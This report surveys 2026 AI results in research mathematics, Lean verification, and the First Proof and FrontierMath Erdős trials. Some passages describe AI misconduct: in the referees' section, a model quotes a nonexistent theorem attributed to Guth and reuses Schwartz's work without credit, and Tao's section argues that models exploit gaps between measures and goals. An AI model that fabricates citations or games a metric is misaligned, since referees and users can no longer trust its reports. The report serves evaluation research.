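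An unreleased OpenAI model found arrangements that do. One can treat the points of a square grid as numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with numbers from much higher-dimensional systems, which contain many more steps of length exactly one, and then projected the points back onto the plane. As the dimension d rises, the number of points and the number of unit steps from each point both grow exponentially. If there were 100^d points with 2^d steps from each, the number of steps from each point would be the number of points raised to the power of about 0.15. Any fixed positive power is enough to refute the conjecture.

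OpenAI published the proof with comments from nine mathematicians. Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended a human-written version to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". Jacob Tsimerman called the proof "a really impressive piece of work". These comments are not fully independent, since OpenAI published them and Tsimerman announced in July that he was joining the company. Mathematicians' later work is more independent evidence. Within weeks they had substantially improved the result, and Quanta Magazine reports that four of them, including Bloom, who had rebuked OpenAI seven months earlier, used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture, about sums and products.

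### A counterexample that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns polynomial maps, which take in several numbers and return equally many, each calculated by a polynomial. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero constant everywhere, another polynomial map can always undo the first. In July 2026 a counterexample found with Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, showed that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions.

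To check a counterexample, one computes the determinant, confirms that it is constant, and finds two different points that the map sends to the same place. Such a map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to two. Standard algebra software can do the whole calculation, so nobody has to trust the company or the model.

Finding such a map is far harder. Restricting the search to polynomials of degree three in three variables, with whole-number coefficients from −2 to 2, still leaves about 10^42 maps to try. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao judged that brute force was highly unlikely to have found the counterexample. The polynomials don't show how many candidates failed first or what a person suggested along the way.

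### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. As Quanta Magazine explains, the prize version allows an outside force to act on the fluid, as long as the force is smooth.

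On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that blowup can happen. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that this was only the second Millennium problem to be solved. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, which is about a century of machine time if they all ran throughout. OpenAI released a computer-checked version of the proof with the announcement.

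Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released proofs of blowup with a smooth force for several related equations, including the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without internal friction. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, traces the work to earlier papers by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. He describes their strategy as repeatedly adding small, rapidly varying corrections to a flow. The slower parts of the flow amplify each correction so that it dominates by the time the next is added. The earlier proofs required a force that was not fully smooth. Alpöge and Buckmaster removed that limitation with significant AI input, and released their work far earlier than they had planned.

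Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about the unpublished work. *anaguma's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, relays Buckmaster's account that the pair had worked on the problem for a year with Claude and with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. They had put their drafts into Codex, and Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told Live Science that it had not seen the work and that Buckmaster's prompts over the previous two months could not have influenced the model. Outsiders cannot check either account, and Alpöge works for OpenAI's main competitor.

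The dispute affects what can be concluded about the model from the proof, but not whether the theorem is true. If the model worked out the strategy from published papers, it showed that it could pick a promising approach and carry it through. If the strategy came from someone's drafts, the result is mainly evidence that the model could carry an approach through. Either way, people had already developed the broad approach.

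On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without an outside force. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls this stronger than OpenAI's result. OpenAI's version included an outside force, which left open whether that force caused the blow-up.

### The Riemann hypothesis

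On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero lies on a single line. This implies that the number of primes up to x never differs from its expected value by much more than the square root of x. Maier (2026) remarks in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that new proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong.

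Alpöge published a short statement and 17 million lines of computer code, with no conventional paper. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the statement at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had prepared for the problem since he was a student. He directed Claude towards combining two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and found the right situation to try them on the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The argument is based on one that Sergei Stepanov used to prove a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. Stepanov's method depends on counting zeros more than once, which is hard to imitate with whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating it with a chain of constructions called theta lifts, whose length grows as the square root of the range of numbers under study. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

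This account comes from a participant who works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and nobody has rerun the work without him. A rough comparison is an earlier attempt in August, when an unreleased research version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis with very little human input and failed. Anthropic disclosed the failure, along with an advance on a related question. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2%. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the attempt used 60 sub-agents and tried 650 ideas that failed.

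Other things changed between August and November besides Alpöge's involvement, so he should not get all the credit for the difference. Mowshowitz notes that Alpöge's timeline of the advances begins on 6 October with a result from OpenAI, the "Stepanov determinant", and ends on 16 November. Claude may also have improved. It is fair to conclude that an expert and a model proved the hypothesis together, with the model supplying some of the decisive ideas.

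### What a check in Lean establishes

Alpöge wrote the proof with Claude in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one that software has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines. The Riemann proof is almost seven times as long as Mathlib, so nobody could have checked it by reading.

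A large group of volunteers verified the announced proof within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) sets out four checks that each guard against a different way of being fooled.

| Check | What could otherwise go wrong | What the volunteers did |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis | The code proves a different or easier claim | Relied on a statement already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted |
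| The code compiles | The proof has gaps or works only on its author's machine | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output |
| The code proves that statement | The author has quietly redefined a term | Compared the two statements with two independent tools |
| The proof is valid | The code exploits a bug in Lean | Ran several proof checkers, in different programming languages, on an inert copy |

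Two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false argument, assuming that standard set theory is sound, so the remaining room for error is tiny. People can rely on Alpöge's proof, though they cannot yet read it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) also describes Alessandro Masullo's 940-page manuscript on the same problem, written without AI and released on the same day. Readers using AI models reported problems in that manuscript within about eight hours, so although its argument is readable, it cannot yet be relied on.

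Lean certifies only the theorem in the code. If a company also publishes a written proof, that proof may use a different argument and contain its own errors. According to Torres's summary of their paper, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to its written one. The theorem is still true, but a mathematician who wants to build on the written argument has to check it separately.

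Lean doesn't check whether a result is new, either. If someone had translated the ten solutions from October 2025 into Lean, any correct proofs among them would have passed as easily as the Riemann proof did. Lean also accepts trivial theorems as readily as deep ones, so someone has to judge importance. The code looks the same whether a model worked alone or a mathematician guided it at every step, so claims about autonomy depend on records of the work, which companies often hold and do not publish.

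### What the announcements leave out

Tao complains that announcements often leave out how many attempts were made, how much computing they used, how much people helped and how much the solution overlaps with earlier literature. Epoch AI adds that isolated announcements do not allow a fair comparison between models.

The largest gap in the public record is failed attempts. Anthropic's August report helpfully includes failures, but nobody outside the companies has a full list of the famous problems their models have tried and failed to solve. Projects that report failures give a more sober picture. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a team that tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solution on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other 8. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a member of the team, said that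 an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. In May 2026 another DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or about 2.5%.

Counting failed attempts raises the cost per solution. The DeepMind team put its cost at a few hundred dollars per problem. If that means $300 for each problem attempted, the nine solutions cost nearly $12,000 each. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI gave the number of agents and the hours, which shows the scale of the effort but not its cost. Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof describes months of work with Claude but doesn't let readers estimate what another team would have to spend.

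Human help varied widely. OpenAI attributes the unit distance construction to its model, while the Riemann proof had an expert involved throughout. Some help was elicitation, which supplies no mathematics. Barreto and Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they led it to believe that the problem was easier than it was. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to check the solutions. Alpöge, by contrast, contributed ideas about how the proof might go. The phrase "found with Claude Fable" leaves it unclear which kind of help the Jacobian counterexample needed.

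The October 2025 announcement fails completely when judged on overlap with earlier work. The unit distance result does well, since nobody had successfully applied those tools to the problem before. The Jacobian counterexample also does well, because a published one would have ended the search decades ago. The Navier–Stokes proof is closest to work others were doing at the time. The Riemann proof draws on much of modern number theory, but so would any human proof, and using known results is different from finding an existing proof in the literature.

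None of the cases supports a ranking of models. Outsiders could not run the model that solved the unit distance problem. Two groups worked on blowup in the same months, but their budgets and expertise differed, and Buckmaster and Alpöge used tools from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Why counting solutions is a poor target

Bloom's list now has 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, and companies have begun to use it as an informal benchmark. Tao thinks this invites Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim for it. In the past, solving a hard problem usually brought other benefits, because the solver developed a technique, taught it to students and explained it to colleagues. Mathematicians could therefore use the number of solutions as a rough measure of general progress. Tao argues that AI is especially likely to break this link, because generative models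 are designed to produce output that looks satisfactory. This makes them good at finding gaps between a measure and what it is supposed to measure. AI companies also have financial reasons to pursue results they can count and advertise.

People have already submitted dozens of AI-generated proofs to sites such as the Erdős database. No expert has yet volunteered to check many of them, and in several cases the submitters say they are not qualified to do so themselves. Bloom complains of 100- to 200-page papers that no human has read or ever will read.

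Tao's remedy is to value the work that follows a proof. Someone has to verify the proof and explain it clearly, and other mathematicians have to digest it, which means understanding its ideas well enough to use them. Eventually the result becomes part of the field's standard theory, often with a better proof than the first. Tao considers this last stage the most valuable and the hardest to automate. He adds that polished AI text can even slow digestion, because it lacks the signs of struggle that human authors tend to leave, which help readers see where to concentrate.

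Some of the recent results are much better understood than others. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked the three results announced on 20 November by how well people had digested them. The Euler result, which had a proof that people could read, came first, and the Riemann proof came last. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Riemann proof: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". But experts can digest an AI proof quickly. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported in October that they had already unpacked an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement which says that the zeros keep at least some fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can occur.

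A proof that nobody understands is still evidence that its makers could prove the theorem. Understanding the proof helps people describe the ability behind it more precisely. Until specialists have worked through the 17 million lines, they cannot say how much of the proof is new and how much is an enormous but routine calculation. Alpöge himself expects others to simplify it drastically.

### Why one hard success can be enough

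Much of this criticism can be answered. A single proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with AI's help would show that AI can help solve the hardest problems in mathematics, however many earlier attempts failed. Undisclosed attempts are a serious problem when each has a fair chance of a false success, but a Lean check almost removes that chance. If a false proof had a one-in-a-million chance of passing all the checks, the chance that at least one would pass in 10,000 secret attempts would be only about 1%. Blind guessing would not explain the success either, because no realistic amount of computing would be enough to find a valid proof of that length by guessing.

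Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about advanced AI, argues in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that the Riemann hypothesis is harder to dismiss than the earlier results, because people had named it in advance as a warning sign for decades. With the earlier results, a sceptic could reasonably ask whether AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it. Forecasters did not expect a proof of the hypothesis so soon. A week before it, forecasts on the site Metaculus pointed to 2035, although Mowshowitz cautions that many users there do not keep their predictions up to date.

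The reply succeeds for the claim that such a proof is possible. The proof shows what a leading model and a number theorist who had prepared for the problem since his student days could do together over months of work. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything that one can definitely test. That is plausible, since a reliable check lets a system discard its failures and keep trying, but it is a prediction about other tasks, and mathematics has unusually good checks. A single proof also can't establish a success rate. Estimating one requires choosing the problems before the attempts begin and reporting every result, as the First Proof project does with research questions whose solutions nobody has published.

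## Controlled trials on unsolved and unpublished mathematics

In 2026 two projects set out to measure success rates on research mathematics in this way. First Proof, run by university mathematicians, uses research questions whose answers its contributors know but have not published. FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark from Epoch AI, uses conjectures that were still open when the list was made. The best system in First Proof's latest round passed nine of ten problems, while the best model in the first run of FrontierMath Erdős solved two of 68. These results are compatible, because a lemma that a specialist proved in a few weeks is much easier than a conjecture that specialists have failed to settle for decades.

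### Questions whose answers nobody has published

Current models search the literature so well that a correct answer to a research question may show only that the model found the right paper. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) proposed avoiding this by using questions that had come up in a mathematician's own work and that the mathematician had since solved, but whose solutions had never appeared online or in a talk. Such questions are known to have answers, and the people who solved them know roughly how hard they were. Most of the first ten questions were lemmas, intermediate results on the way to a larger theorem.

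The first batch, in February 2026, was an informal experiment. The organisers released ten questions whose proofs were about five pages long, posted the encrypted answers and gave the public about a week before releasing the key. Anyone could take part, and nobody checked how much humans had helped. There was no marking scheme, so the batch has no score. In the organisers' own preliminary tests, which allowed one attempt per question, the best public models struggled with many of them.

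The organisers ran the trial themselves for the second batch, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*. Contributors submitted problems with proofs of at most eight pages. They agreed not to discuss the problems or proofs with AI systems that retain data, and not to work for AI companies while involved. They also recorded in advance what was new in each proof and how hard the problem had been. Another expert checked each human solution.

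The contributors then tried the candidate problems on several models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a 30-minute limit. The organisers dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another because a model found a reference by searching that quickly gave the answer. None of these models solved any of the ten problems in the final set.

Four systems took part. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received one prompt per problem. The other three were university harnesses: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, the Moonshot Harness from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton. First Proof started each harness on a fresh rented machine and gave it 24 hours with no further human input. The developers did not control the runs, so they had almost no chance to steer a model or discard a bad answer.

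Thirty specialists refereed the answers much as they would journal papers. Two or three read each answer, and they saw animal names in place of the systems' names. An editorial board then used their reports to give each answer one of four grades.

| Grade | Meaning | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Referees had only stylistic objections | 5 |
| Minor revisions | The faults were easy to correct, and no one would need to review the correction | 12 |
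| Major revisions | The strategy might work, but repairing the flaw would take significant effort | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy was not clearly salvageable | 19 |

There were 39 answers instead of 40 because faults in OpenAI's service stopped ProofCouncil from answering one problem. The top two grades counted as a pass, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing answer. ProofCouncil passed six, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness five each, and Momus one. The missing answer probably explains why *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) credited the best system with "six or seven". ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, ProofCouncil's main model, solved the problem that ProofCouncil couldn't answer.

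*ProofCouncil* (2026) puts the cost of its ProofCouncil harness at about $350 per problem, against $12 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone. On the nine problems that both systems answered, the harness passed six and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone passed four, so each additional pass cost roughly $1,500.

Tao calls First Proof an independent assessment. He was also one of the principal investigators of the UCLA harness, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both given the project money. Blind refereeing limits how much these ties could affect the grades, and the organisers published the answers, referee reports and logs for others to inspect.

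### What the referees objected to

Many answers covered the routine steps in detail but the hardest one only briefly. Some justified the key claim by "standard arguments", and others cited papers that did not contain it. In the most extreme case, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered a geometry problem posed by Larry Guth by quoting a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Guth, which contains no such result, and then deduced the answer trivially.

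All three referees caught that error, but others were harder to see. On a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation, the same system treated a published result that holds "almost everywhere" as if it held everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would find this mistake hard to isolate. ProofCouncil's answer to the same problem was essentially flawless. It took a different route from the human proof and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result. The human proof took four to five weeks and required a team with two kinds of expertise.

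Credit for earlier work was often missing. In 2025 Richard Schwartz published a theorem about paper Möbius bands, and he set a variant of it as a problem. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof. Some answers reused his terminology and his labels for lines without acknowledging the source, which the organisers say would count as plagiarism in a human submission. Schwartz had written beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own. All the answers followed the outline of his paper, although one included a construction that surprised the referees.

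A pass therefore means that the mathematics was correct or easy to correct, though the answer may not have been ready to publish. Under the rules, any correct and comprehensible solution received at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations.

### The third batch

The third batch, which ran in October, allowed problems with proofs of up to twelve pages and scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Incorrect answers could receive negative marks, while blank answers and acknowledged partial results scored zero for correctness. This was meant to discourage systems from giving experts wrong proofs to read. The table combines the entries in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) with pass counts from a paper by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026). *From Solvers to Research* counted a pass when the referees' average correctness score was at least 0.5, which allows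 for minor errors.

| System | Main models | Passed, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and GPT-6 Astra, with models from Anthropic and Google | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | One call per problem | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36. MerLean ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness but passed fewer problems than the model did alone, so a harness does not guarantee a better result. Siege left some problems blank, so its three passes came from fewer than ten answers.

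First Proof (2026) concluded from Humanize's result that open-weight models trail the leading models by more in research mathematics than on general benchmarks. All of Humanize's answers, which cost about $2,000 in total, contained major errors. This is strong evidence about Kimi K3 in this harness, but one entry cannot show how open-weight models perform in general.

Citations had improved since June, but only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cited sources adequately. ProofCouncil raised that number to seven. About a third of its answers still received negative average scores, and First Proof reports this as evidence that exposition remains weak.

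Pooling the batches into one success rate would be a mistake. The first had no grades, and the second and third used different problems, proof-length limits and marking schemes. Only the third gave systems a reason to leave a difficult problem blank. The systems also changed. ProofCouncil ran mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro in June and used newer models in October.

Ten problems are also too few to measure small improvements. Seven passes out of ten are compatible with an underlying success rate from about 35% to 93%. OpenAI's entry rose from five passes to seven, which could partly reflect an easier set of problems. ProofCouncil's official count rose by three, but First Proof reports an improvement of two because it credits ProofCouncil with the answer it lost in June.

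Later attempts at the same problems should also be treated separately. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count their own harness, Ansatz, as passing all ten second-batch problems. Its verifier was another AI model, some searches continued over several sessions, and one of the ten passes was for a partial result. Ansatz may well be better than the systems tested in June, but its passes did not require approval from the same referees.

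### Sixty-eight open conjectures

FrontierMath Erdős uses unsolved problems instead of problems with unpublished answers. Thomas Bloom had criticised people for using his catalogue of Erdős problems as a benchmark, because the problems vary so much in difficulty and importance. For this test, he chose the ones he considered hardest and most interesting from the 652 still open in August 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a human solution to any of the chosen problems had to merit a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives Bloom's rough estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard, including the unit distance conjecture.

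The list contains 68 conjectures from 65 problems. One problem is to find how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark includes a separate conjecture for each.

Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can use algebra software, Lean and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. To succeed, it must submit a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation. A program called Comparator checks that the proof establishes exactly the required statement and adds no assumptions. The fixed protocol addresses undisclosed attempts, unknown costs, human help and unequal comparisons between models.

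In the first run, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. GPT-6 Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247 and took 15 and 16 hours.

OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the harness charged it at an older model's rates, and attempts that appeared to reach the $300 limit had used $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and excluded a third solution, which had cost $405. The corrected score counts only solutions within the intended budget, but the model might have paced its work differently with accurate budget information.

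The excluded solution settled the first problem in Bloom's catalogue, a 1931 question about sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, which have a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2^n.

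### Repeated attempts and the price of a solution

Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets and different settings. These attempts do not count towards its benchmark score. Across all attempts, it solved five conjectures at least once.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
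| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Of the other 63 conjectures, 56 had two to five completed attempts each, and none of these 172 attempts succeeded. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time on two problems and failed every time on most of the rest, so its 3% score mainly reflects how many of the problems it could solve, rather than a 3% chance of solving each one.

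The counts for individual problems are still small. One success in three attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 90%. A model with a 63% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail three times in a row about 5% of the time. Some of the 56 may therefore be solvable at the same budget.

Repeated attempts also help in comparing models. If one model solves two of 68 problems and another solves none, that is normally weak evidence that the first is better. But GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts. A model equally good at those problems would almost certainly have solved at least one of them in the benchmark run, and the four other models solved neither.

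The expected cost of a solution is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. At $300 an attempt and two successes in 68, that is $300 × 68 / 2 = $10,200, which Adamczewski and Bloom round to $10,000. They suggest that this may be a modest price for settling an important open problem. But two successes give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Treating the 68 as a sample of similar problems gives a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 10% for the rate, or about $3,000 to more than $80,000 per solution.

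The average also poorly predicts the cost of solving a particular conjecture. The six solutions of problem 74 cost an average of about $160 each, but nobody knows what budget would settle the colouring problem, if any would. Spending more produced more solutions, but at a higher average cost. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures solved. Some of that money went on re-solving the same conjectures, so the figure does not show how quickly returns fall as budgets grow.

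### What happened after August

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That is a quarter of a list chosen for its difficulty, solved within about two months of the list's publication. The total includes solutions by anyone, with any budget and any amount of human help, so it is not a benchmark score of 25%, and the controlled score for GPT-6 Astra remains two.

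On 6 October, OpenAI released 719 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that solved many of the conjectures at once. OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results across most areas of mathematics. It also said that it had posed about 4,000 problems, which is far more than most announcements have disclosed. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI classed 63% of the families as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases.

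About eleven problems were posed for each family of results. Jiang and colleagues point out in their survey that OpenAI selected and combined the outputs, so this ratio is only a rough guide to how often the model succeeded. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost of a typical result at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them would raise the cost per result to about $1,100 to $11,000.

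About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and readers had to rely on the written argument for the rest. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error had invalidated a construction they shared, and another 14 needed repairs. Leech and colleagues regard repairs as normal for mathematics at this level. The release is strong evidence that AI can now produce research results in bulk. However, only ten proofs came with the prompts, so outsiders could not repeat the exercise as they can with FrontierMath Erdős.

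Published solutions also create a problem for future tests, since later models may learn them in training. None of the models Epoch AI had evaluated by 29 October had a published knowledge cutoff later than June, so their scores are unaffected. For later models, Epoch AI can remove the conjectures solved before the training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. This keeps the comparison fair, but the benchmark gets harder over time because the remaining conjectures are those that every attempt has failed to solve.

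### Finding a solution and checking it

Some problems are hard to solve but have solutions that anyone can check quickly, such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Two other benchmarks contain only problems of this type. HorizonMath has 101, whose solutions are exact formulas, better values in optimisation problems, or objects not known to exist. FrontierMath: Open Problems has 50, each with its own checking program. Models don't have to write proofs for either benchmark, so nobody has to formalise them.

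But they can't cover most of research mathematics, because most open problems require a proof of a general statement. Passing the check also doesn't always amount to a proof. HorizonMath accepts a formula if it matches a known numerical value to high precision, and uses a language model to catch answers that simply hard-code the number. In July 2026, the organisers of FrontierMath: Open Problems removed two problems because the checking programs could not identify correct solutions reliably enough.

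These tests may also include problems with no solution. A program can confirm that a proposed object works, but if no such object exists, every model will fail. FrontierMath: Open Problems estimates that 10–40% of its problems, or between 5 and 20 of the 50, have no solution. A perfect score is therefore probably impossible, and nobody knows the highest possible score. FrontierMath Erdős largely avoids this difficulty by accepting disproofs, but a model would still fail on a conjecture that can be neither proved nor disproved from Lean's axioms.

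Lean has its own disadvantage, since a model may find a correct argument but run out of money before it finishes formalising it. The unit distance proof was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that then had to be formalised too. Epoch AI therefore describes its scores as measuring whether models can solve and formalise a problem within the budget. The scores may greatly understate how often models find the mathematical idea.

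The formal statement must also be right. *h1* (2026) reports proofs of eight targets from Formal Conjectures, an open library of research problems written in Lean. Two of the formal statements had to be corrected before they could be proved. One used a property of a graph instead of the same property of the graph's complement, in which connected and unconnected pairs are swapped. Fifty of the statements in FrontierMath Erdős came from the same library. An AI pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them.

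The number of statements an AI resolves depends on which ones it attempts. The Google DeepMind agent attempted all 353 Erdős statements then in Formal Conjectures, including parts and variants of larger problems, and resolved nine. The nine came from seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of the seven unambiguously resolved. The agent's 2.5% success rate is not directly comparable to GPT-6 Astra's 3%, because Bloom chose his 68 for their difficulty and importance, whereas the 353 were those that volunteers had already formalised.

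First Proof avoids formalisation, and its referees can judge writing and attribution, but it needs many specialists. Thirty of them assessed 39 answers, and specialists would have to repeat most of that work for every new system. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* that a main finding of the second batch was "how hard it is to check these solutions". On one matroid problem, the referees spent a long time deciding whether they could fill a gap in ProofCouncil's answer. They thought the missing claim was probably true, but rejected the answer because proving it would take substantial work.

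This limits how useful such systems are to a working mathematician. When a system produces ten arguments and one is right, Lean can easily identify the right one if all ten are formal. If they are ordinary written proofs, an expert may have to read all ten, and the most plausible errors take the longest to find. First Proof's third batch uses negative marks to try to account for that burden in the score.

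### Which problems get into a trial

First Proof excluded problems that earlier models could handle. This keeps the test demanding, but the scores do not estimate how often AI can prove an ordinary lemma. Progress can also look more abrupt than it was, because the models used for screening score zero on the final set by design. Screening probably had little effect on the second batch, where only two candidates were dropped after it, both because the literature nearly contained the answer. The limits on proof length also exclude much of the hardest research.

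FrontierMath Erdős has no such limit, but it covers only the areas that interested Erdős and Bloom. Seven of its problems concern Sidon sets, collections of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Bloom thinks it unlikely that a single insight would solve all seven, but if one did, a model's score would rise by 10 percentage points. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead samples conjectures at random. A random sample is better than Bloom's list for estimating how AI performs on the conjectures mathematicians typically publish, but worse for detecting achievements that specialists would consider important.

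All these trials begin with a question that somebody else has chosen. Abouzaid and colleagues argue that much of the important work in modern mathematics is finding the right question and inventing the concepts needed to answer it. Grigori Perelman could prove the Poincaré conjecture only because William Thurston had found a new way to think about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had devised a process for changing their shape. First Proof's organisers say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether an AI system could make contributions like Thurston's and Hamilton's. Such a test is difficult partly because a new definition cannot be checked against an answer key, and mathematicians may need years to find out whether it is useful.

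## Benchmarks with answer keys and the audits of them

Refereed proofs and Lean checks take a lot of work or money, so most tests of AI use questions that somebody has already answered. The benchmark's maker collects or writes the questions and stores an answer to each. A program gives a model the questions and compares its replies with the stored answers. The score is usually the percentage that match. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring and 40.7% used nothing else. Coding benchmarks usually replace the stored answer with tests, which are short programs that run the model's code and check what it does.

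A model that guesses at random on multiple-choice questions with four options scores about 25%, so a score of 70% is only 60% of the way from chance to a perfect score. Epoch AI corrects for guessing before combining scores from different benchmarks.

### What 29 reviewers found

Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened out papers that did not present a suitable benchmark, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected 445 of these and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

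| Fault | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No definition of the ability | 21.8% |
| A definition that other researchers would dispute | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| No complete real-world tasks | More than 90% |
| Questions drawn only from readily available data | 12.3% |
| No comparison with human performance | 67.6% |
| No error estimate or statistical test | 84.0% |
| No evidence that the benchmark measures the ability | 46.6% |

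A vague definition makes a score hard to interpret. Two benchmarks of "harmlessness" may disagree because their makers had different harms in mind. Even a clear definition often covers several skills at once, as 61.2% of the benchmarks' definitions did, and a single total can't show which skill a model was weak in. About a fifth of the benchmarks also required answers in a strict format, so a model could lose the point for a correct answer in the wrong format.

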